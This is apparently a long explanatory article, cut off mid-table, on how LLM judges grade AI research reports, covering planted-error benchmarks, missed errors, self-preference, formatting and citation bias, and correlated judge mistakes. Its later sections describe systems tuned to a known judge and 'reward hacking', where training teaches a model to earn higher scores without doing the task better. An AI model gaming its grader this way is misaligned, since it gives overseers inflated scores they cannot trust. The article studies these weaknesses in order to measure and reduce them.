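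Asking the same question every day can reveal some errors even without an answer key. Suppose a chatbot gives the tax rate as 24% on 50 days and 20% on another 20, while the real rate stays the same. At least 20 of the 70 answers must be wrong, whichever rate is correct. In general, if the most common answer appears *m* times in *n* attempts, at least *n* − *m* answers are wrong. This assumes the question has only one right answer. If the tax question doesn't name a country, 24% and 20% could both be right.

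A chatbot that answers "20%" on all 70 days is consistent, even if the correct rate was 24% throughout. Checking only for consistency would then give a minimum of zero errors, when the actual number is 70. Knowing when the fact changed helps in some of these cases. If the rate changes on day 36 and the chatbot's answer never does, at least 35 answers are wrong, and the grader can work this out without knowing either rate. If the fact didn't change, the grader needs a key or outside evidence to detect an answer that is wrong every day. The hand-graded questions supply that key, but asking them for ten weeks still tests only 22 questions. A similar test can look for contradictions between pairs of claims from different reports.

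### Questions that later events answer

Another way to avoid an outdated key is to ask a question before anyone knows the answer. For example, a tester could ask several systems on March 1 what the UK's inflation rate for March will be, save their answers, and grade them when the official figure comes out in April. The question has to name the exact statistic and publication, or people may argue later about which figure counts. Neither the systems nor the judge could have learned the answer in training, and grading requires little more than comparing two numbers.

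This approach tests forecasts, and a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was reasonable. If a report gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been sound. The Brier score, one common way to grade such forecasts, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower is better. Only an average over many forecasts can show which system is better. Twenty reports with five forecasts each would give 100 results, though forecasts about the same election or economy would tend to succeed or fail together.

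Most claims in a research report aren't forecasts. A 100-claim report on the UK economy might contain five predictions specific enough to grade. The other 95 claims would describe past events, current policies or other people's research, and a correct inflation forecast wouldn't show that any of them were true. Many predictions are also too vague to grade, such as a statement that a scandal will damage trust for years.

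Later events sometimes settle claims about the past or present. A statistics office may revise a provisional figure, or a company may dispute a description of its work, as UBS did. But these corrections are a poor basis for estimating how many errors reports contain, because people may investigate a prominent study by a large firm but never notice a false claim in an ordinary report.

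## How often do LLM judges miss errors in research reports?

Every automatic score described so far depends on the verdicts of an LLM judge. Researchers test these judges by comparing their verdicts with people's, or by deliberately damaging a good report and checking whether the judge detects the damage.

A comparison with people tests the judge on errors that systems really make. But people also make mistakes, and a typical sample contains few false claims for the judge to find. Planted errors largely avoid both problems, but they may not resemble real ones. (Huang and colleagues also used them to test human experts.)

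### Why high agreement can hide missed errors

Like plain accuracy, agreement with people favors a judge that rarely rejects claims. When 5% of the claims are false, a judge that misses all of them loses only 5 percentage points of agreement, while one that catches them all but wrongly rejects 10% of the true claims loses 9.5 points.

In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) found that three LLMs missed most of the bad labels in a grammar test, even though they usually agreed with human judges. About 20 people judged each of 348 pairs of English sentences, choosing the more natural sentence in each pair. In 19 pairs (5.5%), no more than half of them chose the sentence that the test's creators had marked as correct. Approving every label would therefore give about 94.5% agreement with the human majority. Given the same task, the LLMs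 agreed with the majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of the pairs, but they found only 9% to 20% of the bad labels. A single person agreed with the majority on 86.9% of the pairs and found 47% of the bad labels.

The same arithmetic applies to research reports, although nineteen bad labels is a small number and judging grammar differs from checking facts. If people label 100 claims from a good report and find five false, a judge that catches four of them agrees with people only three points more often than a judge that catches one. If a study publishes only the agreement rate, readers can't tell how many errors the judge missed.

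### REFLECT: one planted error at a time

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, avoid this problem by giving judges a damaged copy of every document. Their benchmark, REFLECT, contains 472 pairs, each made up of an original and a copy with one error. In 200 pairs the document is a research report. In the other 272 it is a log of the steps that a research agent took, with 140 errors in the agent's reasoning and 132 in its use of tools such as search. The researchers made the pairs in four steps:

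1. They took reports and logs from strong research systems and checked that the intended error wasn't already present at the chosen spot.
2. A language model rewrote one passage or step to introduce the error and left the rest unchanged.
3. Automatic filters removed failed edits, such as those that made no real difference.
4. Two people with graduate-level expertise in language processing checked that the copy contained the intended error, that the original didn't, and that the edit had caused no other major error.

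The edits are often tiny. One changes "selenate" to "selenite" in a sentence about fertilizing crops. Another swaps citation numbers 6 and 7. In one log, an agent looking for dark matter results searches again for an experiment it has already covered instead of a different one.

The two checkers agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.86, and settled their disagreements by discussion, so most copies probably contain the intended kind of error. Their agreement is weaker evidence for specialized facts, because experts in language processing can see that "selenate" became "selenite" but may not know whether the new sentence is false.

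### What a score of 47.5% means

In the main test, each judge scored the original and the damaged copy separately, without knowing that they formed a pair. It rated several qualities, such as factual accuracy and coherence, and the researchers averaged the ratings. The judge succeeded only if the original scored higher than the damaged copy, so a tie counted as a failure.

| Judge | Reports | Logs: reasoning | Logs: tool use |
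|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-codex | 47.5% | 26.4% | 54.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 46.5% | 45.7% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 43.5% | 37.1% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.5% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.0% | 37.1% | 50.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.0% | 19.3% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.5% | 15.0% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.5% | 24.1% | 28.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 27.0% | 25.0% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.5% | 32.6% | 20.5% |
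| Gemma 3 27B | 20.0% | 7.1% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.5% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.5% | 4.5% | 3.0% |

No judge reached 55% in any column. A judge with no skill would get half the share of pairs without a tie, not 50%, so 47.5% isn't necessarily worse than chance. A judge that overlooks every error and scores consistently gives both versions the same score each time, which results in 0%. If its scores instead vary at random, so that 60% of the pairs get unequal scores, it will favor the original in half of those and get 30%.

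For the same reason, 47.5% isn't a detection rate. If GPT-5.3-codex gave both reports the same score in 40% of pairs, it preferred the damaged copy in only 12.5% and was right in 79% of the pairs where it had a preference. If it never gave equal scores, it did no better than guessing. A judge might also notice a one-word error and reasonably decide that it doesn't change a long report's rating. The result does show that a single error often doesn't lower the overall score, so two reports with the same score can differ in accuracy.

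In 30 of the 200 report pairs, the planted error is poor writing, such as "admit" instead of "admits", which doesn't affect truthfulness or completeness. The 83 pairs with faulty citations, missing evidence or invented facts are the most relevant to truthfulness. GPT-5.3-codex scored the original report higher in 43 of these, or 51.8%. With so few pairs, its true success rate could plausibly be about ten percentage points higher or lower.

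### Judging one passage at a time

Most judges did much better when they scored a single passage or step instead of the whole document. *Time to REFLECT* compares the two methods for four judges on the reports and the reasoning logs.

| Judge | Whole report | One passage | Whole log | One step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.5% | 56.9% | 24.1% | 55.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.0% | 55.3% | 37.1% | 55.7% |
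| Qwen3-32B | 39.5% | 45.5% | 0.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.5% | 34.0% | 0.7% | 20.0% |

Part of this gain may come from fewer ties, because one error matters more in a paragraph than in a long report. Rating separate qualities also helped. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 56.9% to 23.2% when it gave each passage a single overall score instead.

These results support the claim-by-claim methods described earlier, but they don't show how well passage-by-passage judging would work on a new report. Nobody knows in advance which passage contains the error, so the judge has to score them all, and each sound passage is another chance for a false alarm. Judges also noticed some faults, such as drifting off topic, more easily when they read the whole report.

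Judges scored highest when they compared the two versions side by side and explained their reasoning, though this cost more. Side-by-side comparison is useful for choosing between two drafts, but someone grading a single report has no clean copy to compare it with.

### What people found when they checked VeriScore

Tests with planted errors can't measure how a judge handles the mistakes that models make on their own. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published an audit of VeriScore, which checks claims against web search results. Two of the researchers independently labeled 300 claims from model-written answers without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. VeriScore had marked half of these claims "supported" and half "unsupported".

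Both people gave the same verdict on 203 claims. On those claims, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. Calculating VeriScore's sensitivity and specificity from these percentages also requires knowing how often it labels a claim "supported". It did so for about 43% of the claims in biographies by the study's untrained base model. If the audit's rates hold there, 100 claims would divide as follows.

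| | VeriScore accepts | VeriScore rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 42 | 20 | 62 |
| Unsupported claims | 1 | 37 | 38 |
| Total | 43 | 57 | 100 |

VeriScore's main problem would be false alarms. It would reject 20 of the 62 supported claims (32%) but miss only one of the 38 unsupported ones (about 3%). Together, these errors would lower the measured share of supported claims from 62% to 43%.

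The audit probably overstates how well VeriScore catches false claims. The two annotators could use only the retrieved evidence, so they counted a claim as supported if the search results backed it, even if those results were wrong. The 97% and 65% figures also exclude the claims the annotators disagreed on, which were probably the hardest. The annotators agreed with each other on 78% of the claims they both labeled, while VeriScore agreed with one of them on 80% and with the other on 75%.

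An LLM judge's miss rate depends on how the judge searches, how strict it is and what counts as false. In the DeepFact comparison, where experts could look beyond the retrieved evidence, VeriScore accepted about 23% of the false sentences.

### A better judge can't replace missing evidence

Judges can't detect some errors from the report alone. If an edit swaps two citation numbers, for example, a judge that can't see the sources has almost no way to tell. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) studied this limit by giving the same judge the same text with and without its source.

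In one example, a user asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house. An AI assistant retrieved three passages and answered that they didn't contain enough information. A judge that read only the answer found nothing wrong in three runs, perhaps because the answer sounded careful. When the judge was also given the passages, it found that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

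The researchers, who work at the company Hosho, then tested three judges on 1,100 claims with human labels. Youden's J was between 0.13 and 0.17 when the judges didn't have the source, and between 0.55 and 0.59 when they did. The most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.8, cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but using a more expensive judge did little to make up for not having the source.

A judge can miss fewer errors without the source than with it. On news summaries, a judge that couldn't read the article flagged 93% of the sentences with errors, but also 80% of the correct ones. When it could read the article, it flagged 84% of the sentences with errors and 31% of the correct ones. Comparing only the share of errors caught would favor the judge without the article, although it barely distinguished incorrect sentences from correct ones.

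False alarms can also do harm if a system acts on them. In a test of following instructions, a model's first answers met 84% of the requirements. After the model revised them using feedback from a judge that couldn't see the instructions, they met only 70%. When the model was told to revise its first answers without feedback, they met 87%.

Kumar and colleagues also varied what the judge saw:

- **The wrong source:** a document from another question raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per correct answer.
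- **Extra documents:** burying the right source among 2 to 10 irrelevant ones reduced the share of errors caught by 2 to 5 points.
- **Part of the source:** showing only the three most relevant sentences for each claim, about 11% of the text, reduced the share of errors caught from 92.7% to 90.8%. False alarms rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per correct answer.
- **Numbered sentences:** making the judge cite a numbered source sentence for each error cut false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88.

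The result for three sentences seems to conflict with DeepFact's case for reading whole documents, possibly because the answers in this test were written from a few retrieved passages, so the evidence for a claim was often in one place. Some caution about the study is also warranted, because only 32 of the 81 predictions that the researchers tested met the thresholds they had set in advance.

### When a reference answer helps

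*No Free Labels* (Krumdick and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 1,200 model responses with human labels, including answers to finance questions. The judges did poorly on questions they couldn't answer themselves. Giving them correct answers written by people greatly improved their agreement with human graders and reduced their preference for their own output. The judges' weakness is a serious problem for research reports, because people tend to request them for hard questions. Search can supply some of the missing knowledge, but most claims in a new report have no human-written answer to check against.

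A reference can also mislead the judge when many different answers are acceptable. In Kumar and colleagues' test on news summaries, the judge wrongly flagged 31% of the correct sentences when given only the article, and 70% when also given a good human-written summary as a reference. The judge seemed to treat facts missing from the reference as errors, even when the article supported them. But the reference helped on questions with one correct answer.

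The same could happen if a judge checks a research report against an expert's report on the same topic. RubricAtlas found that a typical expert report addressed only about half the relevant questions, so an AI system's report could contain many true claims that the expert left out. An expert report may still be a good source of items for a completeness score, but a claim's absence from it isn't evidence that the claim is false.

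### Long reports that look thorough

Most tests of LLM judges use texts of a few hundred words. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on documents that averaged about 9,250 tokens, including research reports, scientific surveys and medical reviews. Its benchmark, LongJudgeBench, compares the judges' scores or preferences with those of experts. On most tasks it measures agreement about overall quality, so a judge can score low without missing a false claim.

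The researchers tested 32 combinations of several models and four kinds of instruction. Agreement with the expert averaged 56.4%, and the best combination reached 67.4%. As in REFLECT, the chance level isn't always 50%, because a judge that gives two reports the same score fails whenever the expert preferred one. Refusals and documents too long for the model also counted as failures.

Detailed criteria raised average agreement from 54.8% to 70.8% on 200 Chinese research reports from DeepResearch Bench, but only from 41.8% to 47.9% on 640 reports that the researchers collected themselves. The second set had 16 reports for each task. Many of these reports may have been close in quality, which could easily make the experts' own ratings inconsistent.

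Accuracy tended to fall as documents got longer in three of the six datasets, including the 640 research reports, but not in the other three, so length alone didn't explain the errors. More worryingly, a long report can get a high score without answering the question. In one case, a user asked how to simulate an electric field in a chemistry program when the orientation of the molecule was uncertain. The report was about 12,000 tokens long but had only a few sentences about the uncertain orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, and the human score was 5.87.

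In another case, the user asked about "Streamable HTTP", a specific technology, and the report described a different kind of streaming. The same judge gave the report 8.85, while the human score was 5.37. Chen and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common such mistakes are. A claim-by-claim check probably wouldn't catch these mistakes either, because every sentence in the report could be true. Checking the report against a nugget or rubric item about the user's central problem would be more likely to catch them.

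### Judges swayed by citations

A report can also look thorough because it is full of citations. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) tested whether this influences judges. Its benchmark, TraceJudgeBench, includes pairs of answers with the same content, one of which also has source titles, citation markers or similar formatting, so the right verdict is a tie. On one set of 200 pairs, GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Extra length didn't explain this, since source names had a much stronger effect than other added text.

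Stronger instructions to ignore citations removed the judges' preference for them, and the judges still caught at least 93% of clear factual errors. But they began to overlook smaller differences in quality.

Zhao and colleagues tested LLM judges on 100 pairs of answers in which both answers reached the same correct conclusion. In each pair, the plain answer explained every step, while the one with citations left out or weakened a necessary step. Two people independently preferred the plain answer in 91 pairs. When told to put correctness first, Claude chose the plain answer 71.5% of the time and called the rest ties, while DeepSeek chose it 79% of the time. The strictest instruction, which the researchers used as a stress test, reduced GPT-5.5's rate from 100% to 2%. GPT-5.5 had no citation bias on these pairs, so the instruction only made it worse at telling the answers apart.

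A judge that calls everything a tie can look perfectly unbiased, so a test for citation bias should also include answers that differ in quality. Telling the judge to ignore citations would also be risky when it evaluates research reports, because part of its job is to check whether the sources support the claims.

Zhao and colleagues got better results by splitting the task into two steps. A model first rewrites each answer as a plain record of its conclusion, reasoning and missing support, without the citation formatting. A judge then compares the two records. The three commercial judges chose the better answer in 97% to 100% of the pairs. This method cost five to six times as much as a single comparison, or about $20 per 1,000 comparisons with GPT-5.5. Since the model lists the missing support in the first step, it may be doing much of the judging there. Any error it leaves out of the record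 can't affect the verdict.

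## Do models favour their own output, and can systems be tuned to the judge?

A company testing its research system may use the same model family to write the questions and the rubric, produce the reports, and grade them. Each of these steps can introduce a different fault.

| Step | Possible fault |
|---|---|
| Question | The model asks about subjects it already handles well |
| Rubric | The model omits whatever it wouldn't think to put in a report |
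| Report | Developers tune the system to this rubric and this judge, whether or not readers benefit |
| Grade | The judge gives higher marks to text that resembles its own |

Suppose a model lists the nuggets for the question about KPMG's study but leaves out that KPMG began an investigation. A report from the same model will probably leave out the investigation too. If the report contains the other four nuggets, even a fair judge will give it 100% instead of 80%.

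### Do judges rank their own answers higher?

*LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested GPT-4 and two weaker models on news summaries. Each model rated its own summaries and others from 1 to 5, and the paper compared the ratings. If GPT-4 gave Claude 2's summary 2.0 and its own 3.0, Claude 2's normalized score was 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4, where 0.5 would mean no preference. The judges tended to favor their own summaries, and GPT-4 was much better than the other two at recognizing its own text.

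A score of 0.4 could simply mean that GPT-4 wrote the better summary. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, dealt with this by comparing different judges' verdicts on the same answer. Eight models from four companies answered 620 questions that US doctors had submitted to a medical platform. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. The researchers measured self-preference as

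average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer.

First place is rank 1, so a positive result means the model favored its own answer. All eight models did, by an average of 1.22 positions. The ranks below are calculated from the paper's bias figures and win rates.

| Model | Rank it gave its own answers | Rank from the other seven | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
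| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

GPT-5.6 Sol would come first or second if it were the only judge, but the other judges put it slightly below the middle. When all eight judges are counted, Sol comes fourth and Claude Sonnet 5 fifth, but they swap places if no model votes on its own answers. Counting how often a judge picks itself can miss self-preference. The Qwen models usually ranked their own answers near the bottom, but still higher than the other judges ranked them.

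Judges also favored the other model from their own company. The two judges from each company ranked that company's answers 1.27 positions higher than judges from other companies did. Suppose a model ranks its own answers *a* positions higher, and the other model's *s* positions higher, than judges from other companies do. Then (*a* + *s*)/2 = 1.27 and *a* − *s*/7 = 1.22, so *a* is about 1.4 and *s* about 1.2. A different model from the same company is therefore hardly more neutral than the model that wrote the answer.

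The judges favored their own work even when names were hidden. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names on 200 questions, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions. Removing the rubric also made little difference. The judges may be responding to familiar phrasing or reasoning. Ansari and colleagues cite a study by Wataoka and colleagues in which LLM judges rated text they found predictable more highly than people did.

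*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this explanation. Its judges scored selections instead of written text, so there was no writing style to recognize, and self-preference disappeared when the judging was blind. But judges raised their scores for selections labeled as their own and lowered them for those labeled as another's, even when the labels were wrong. Company names may have less effect than "self" labels because a model may not associate its product name with itself. In *UDA* (2025), real names reduced self-preference in large models and increased it in small ones.

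### Bias or better judgment?

A difference between judges doesn't show which one is right. If OpenAI's models were better at medicine than the others, they might be correct to rank their own answers higher. Doctors hadn't finished their blinded review when Ansari and colleagues published their results, so the size of the unjustified preference is still unknown.

Testing whether a judge favours its own output requires a standard from outside the group of judges. *Play Favorites* (2025) warns that without human scores, a judge can look biased because the other models wrote worse answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a trusted "gold" score from the score a judge gives its own answer. Suppose a judge gives its own report 8 and a rival's 7, while experts give both 7. The judge overrates its own report by one point but not the rival's, which suggests bias. If it had also given the rival's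 report 8, it would be equally generous to both. The same subtraction is therefore needed for other models' answers.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) uses questions with known answers, which need no expert scoring, to test whether a judge's preference for its own answers is justified. Even on these questions, a judge may choose its own wrong answer because the question is hard. If a judge chose its own wrong answer over a correct one 40% of the time, and another model's wrong answer to the same questions 35% of the time, only the five-point difference would suggest self-preference.

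The research group Epoch AI grades AI systems on its own office tasks by the standard it applies to employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met this standard. If one of these models ranked its own output above work that did meet it, equal quality couldn't explain the preference. But Epoch set the standard itself, and its graders may also favour work in its house style. In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 made a cluttered chart where an Epoch designer had made a clean one. A judge that prefers dense, detailed output might choose the cluttered chart regardless of who made it.

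A judge's preference for its own work may also be part of a wider preference for AI-written text. Ansari and colleagues describe a study by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which judges favored AI-written medical answers over human ones, largely because of their length and language. Long answers scored well even when the researchers paired them with unrelated questions.

More capable judges don't seem to solve the problem of self-preference. Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce it and could increase it, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

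### Formatting matters more than order

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, distinguish bias from ordinary error. A judge is biased if its verdict changes when something irrelevant changes but the quality doesn't, whereas an ordinary error comes from not knowing the correct answer. They measure bias only on comparisons that the judge got right before they added the irrelevant feature, so that ignorance doesn't count as bias.

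In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) compared several biases and remedies in five judges from 2024 and 2025. In the formatting test, both answers had the same content, but one used markdown (headings, bullet points and bold text) and the other used plain prose, so the right verdict was a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose markdown minus the share in which it chose prose. The length score is calculated the same way for longer and shorter answers. The last two columns show how often the judge matched people's choices on ordinary questions, before and after Soumik's combined remedy.

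| Judge | Formatting bias | Length bias | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 66.0% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 63.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 58.0% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 65.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 65.0% | 65.7% |

The order of the answers barely mattered, with a bias of at most 0.04 for any judge. Formatting mattered more than length for every judge except Llama. To check whether markdown was easier to read, two people compared 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. With only 30 pairs, a rate of 73% may not differ from human preference, but a rate of 97% almost certainly does.

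In the combined remedy, the judge scores five criteria and reasons step by step, then repeats the comparison with the answers in reverse order. If the two verdicts differ, the result is a tie. This raised Claude's agreement with people by 11.5 points, but its formatting bias also rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73, so better agreement doesn't show that a bias has gone. Step-by-step reasoning alone reduced the formatting bias to 0.49.

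The combined remedy can also lower accuracy. In a test where one answer was clearly better but the other looked more appealing, Llama's accuracy fell from 66.5% to 53.5%, because the remedy called a tie whenever the order of the answers changed the verdict, which discarded many correct choices.

For research reports, a simpler solution is to remove the formatting before grading. A claim-by-claim checker largely does this already when it extracts the claims, but a judge that scores the whole report still sees every heading and bullet point.

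### What a system gains from knowing the test

Developers can tune a system to a judge without intending to cheat if they read the published grading method, try changes and keep those that raise the score. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much this could distort results. They built a report-writing system called Crucible and graded it with Auto-ARGUE, an automatic version of Mayfield and colleagues' nugget method. People wrote all the nuggets for the test's 19 report requests without help from a language model.

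Crucible writes its own nuggets, finds passages that answer them and assembles the best sentences into a report with citations. It often covers the test's nuggets by accident. For one request about lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, its own nugget asked how many cases Bayer had lost. The resulting sentence also stated what the lawsuits alleged, which was one of the human nuggets. The researchers then gave Crucible three kinds of inside knowledge:

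- **The method:** Crucible was designed for this kind of grading. It scored at least 16% higher on every measure than a similar system designed for another test, and up to twice as high on some. Other differences between the systems may explain part of this.
- **The judge's prompts:** Crucible ran the judge's own citation check on each sentence and deleted those that failed. Measured citation support rose by 18% to 20%.
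- **The nuggets:** Crucible used the human nuggets instead of its own. Nugget recall rose by 44% to 59%.

Using the nuggets and the prompts together produced scores of 0.97 to 0.99 on every measure, including recall and citation support. Dietz and colleagues don't consider this a real achievement. When they compared an ordinary Crucible report with one produced using this inside knowledge, they disagreed about which contained more relevant facts. One of them found the citations more faithful in the report that used inside knowledge, so the filter may have helped somewhat.

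A later test supports both conclusions. In one part of TREC 2025, filtering raised citation support, as scored by an automatic judge, from 0.83 to 0.99, and every filtered version scored at least 0.97. In another part, where people checked the citations, the team's methods scored between 0.59 and 0.80. The tasks differed, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the judge's scores for the filtered versions were too close together to show differences that large.

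Deleting the claims a judge rejects can make a report more truthful but that judge's score less accurate. Suppose a draft has 80 true and 20 false claims, and the judge accepts 95% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. It accepts 76 true and 6 false claims, so it scores the draft 82%. If the system deletes the rejected claims, 93% of the remaining 82 are true. But the judge will score the report 100% if it repeats its verdicts, so the score will rise by 18 percentage points while truthfulness rises by only 13.

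The six false claims left in this system's reports are the ones the judge misses, so its specificity on them is zero and Youden's J has fallen from 0.65 to 0. A calibration set from before the filter would still give a J of 0.65. A second judge with the same error rates but independent mistakes would score the filtered report about 90%.

### When the score becomes a training reward

Training can have the same effect without a filter. A model writes several reports on a question, the judge scores each one against a rubric, and training makes reports like the high-scoring ones more likely. If a rubric gives 3 points for discussing regulation and the judge awards them for a single vague sentence, the model can learn to add that sentence to every report. If headings raise the score as much as another correct fact, the model may learn to add headings because they are easier to produce.

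Zhou and colleagues warn that biased judges can encourage this kind of "reward hacking", in which a model earns a higher score without doing the task better. They propose training judges on examples where the worse answer has an appealing feature, such as an invented reference. This training reduced the biases while largely preserving the judges' general ability, but it can cover only the features the researchers thought to include.

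Training on a rubric reward can also improve the system, so a rising score could reflect real improvement, tuning to the judge, or both. Developers can estimate how much each contributes by also scoring the system with a second rubric and a different judge, neither used in training. If the training score rises from 60% to 85% but the held-back score rises only from 60% to 68%, then 8 of the 25 points carried over to the held-back test.

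### The dispute over LLM relevance judgments

A similar problem arises in search engine evaluation, where researchers disagree about whether to use language models to label which documents are relevant to each query. Models can do this far more cheaply than people can. Ian Soboroff of NIST argued in 2025 that researchers shouldn't use them for it, and Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz argued the same year that LLM labels still couldn't replace human ones. If a model's labels define the right answer, a system that uses the same model to choose documents will score very well, while a better system will lose points wherever its choices differ from the model's labels.

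The usual reply is that the labels only need to rank systems correctly, and that individual mistakes may average out. In a large comparison, Upadhyay and colleagues reported good results for UMBRELA, an open-source version of the labeling program behind Microsoft's Bing. According to Dietz and colleagues, UMBRELA's rankings of conventional search systems had a Kendall's τ of 0.89 with human rankings, which means the two put about 94% of pairs of systems in the same order.

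Clarke and Dietz then used UMBRELA's labels to reorder the documents each system returned. People judged the new results to be better. But τ fell to 0.63, meaning that UMBRELA's ranking of the systems matched the human ranking on about 82% of pairs. Among the top ten systems, τ was only 0.38, so nearly a third of pairs were in the wrong order.

These findings are compatible, because LLM labels can rank systems well when the systems don't contain an LLM judge and much less well when they do. The critics have the stronger case on research reports, since developers increasingly build LLM judges into their systems. This makes high agreement on older systems weak evidence about new ones. However, Dietz worked on both the search study and *Insider Knowledge*, so confirmation from another team would be valuable.

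Current judges of research reports don't rank systems as well as the 0.89 figure suggests. *UNH @ Rag4Reports* (Tran, McCarthy and colleagues) describes a contest to reproduce a human ranking of report-writing systems. The organizers' Auto-ARGUE reached a τ of 0.64, the best competing entry 0.56, and ranking by report length alone 0.22. One student entry scored reports against a model-written checklist of five items. Its τ was 0.67 for nugget coverage on practice data whose reference came mostly from Auto-ARGUE, but only 0.30 against the human ranking. The entry's agreement with another judge was a poor guide to its agreement with people, although part of the drop came from the human ranking also giving weight to citations.

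### Do the usual remedies work?

Using a judge from another company removes the most direct self-preference. Judges strongly favored the other model from their own company, so the whole family should be excluded. But an outside judge can still share a preference for markdown, as judges from Google, Anthropic and Meta did in Soumik's test. It also can't fix a rubric that favors the report's author, and different model families can make the same mistakes.

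A panel is fairer when no model grades its own family, but using raw scores can still bias the comparison. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers far higher than other judges did, yet scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale because it graded harshly. Removing its scores for OpenAI's reports while keeping them for everyone else's would therefore help OpenAI. Comparing ranks or adjusting for each judge's severity avoids this problem.

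Hiding the rubric protects against copying, and Dietz and colleagues recommend testing systems on platforms that keep such material secret. Secrecy works less well if a language model wrote the rubric, because another model may produce a similar list, or if developers can submit many versions and learn from the scores. New questions and human-written rubric items help with both problems, but secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the rubric is good.

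Removing names from reports is easy and worth doing, since Chae and colleagues found that labels alone could change scores. But the judges in Ansari and colleagues' main test never saw names and still favored their own output by 1.22 positions. Rewriting the text may disguise its author better. *Self Preference Undermines LM Evaluation* (2025) found that some alterations reduced self-preference and made judges more accurate, while others didn't help. Rewriting can also change the facts, so the claim check should still use the original report.

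Making the judge cite evidence limits the influence of its preferences, because a person can look up the passage behind a verdict. In the contest that Tran and colleagues describe, the best competing entry checked only whether cited documents supported the report's sentences. The ranking weighted citations heavily, which favored this approach. But a system can still be tuned to a judge that cites evidence. Crucible's filter used the same kind of citation check and kept the sentences that passed, including any that passed because the judge misread them.

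## Does agreement between models show that a claim is true?

Asking two judges and trusting the claims that both accept catches errors only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. If both accept the same false claim, it isn't flagged, and the result looks just like agreement on a true claim.

### How often two judges accept the same false claim

Take only the false claims. Let *E*₁ be 1 when the first judge accepts a false claim and 0 when it rejects one, and define *E*₂ in the same way for the second judge. The averages of *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the judges' miss rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂. Both judges accept a claim only when *E*₁ × *E*₂ = 1, so the rate of shared error is the average of this product. By the definition of covariance, that average is *p*₁*p*₂ plus the covariance of *E*₁ and *E*₂. The covariance is the correlation, ρ (rho), times the two standard deviations, and a quantity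 that is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Therefore

shared error = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ·√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)·*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The term *p*₁*p*₂ is the overlap that independent mistakes would produce. The rest of the overlap arises because the judges tend to fail on the same claims.

The judge in the first section accepts 30 of 100 false claims. If a second judge has the same miss rate and its errors are independent of the first judge's, both accept 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both accept 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.21 = 15.3%. The second judge then catches only about 15 of the first judge's 30 misses, instead of 21.

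The table below applies this to the ten reports with 900 true and 100 false claims, assuming that the judges' errors are as correlated on true claims as on false ones.

| Claims accepted by | Total | False | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
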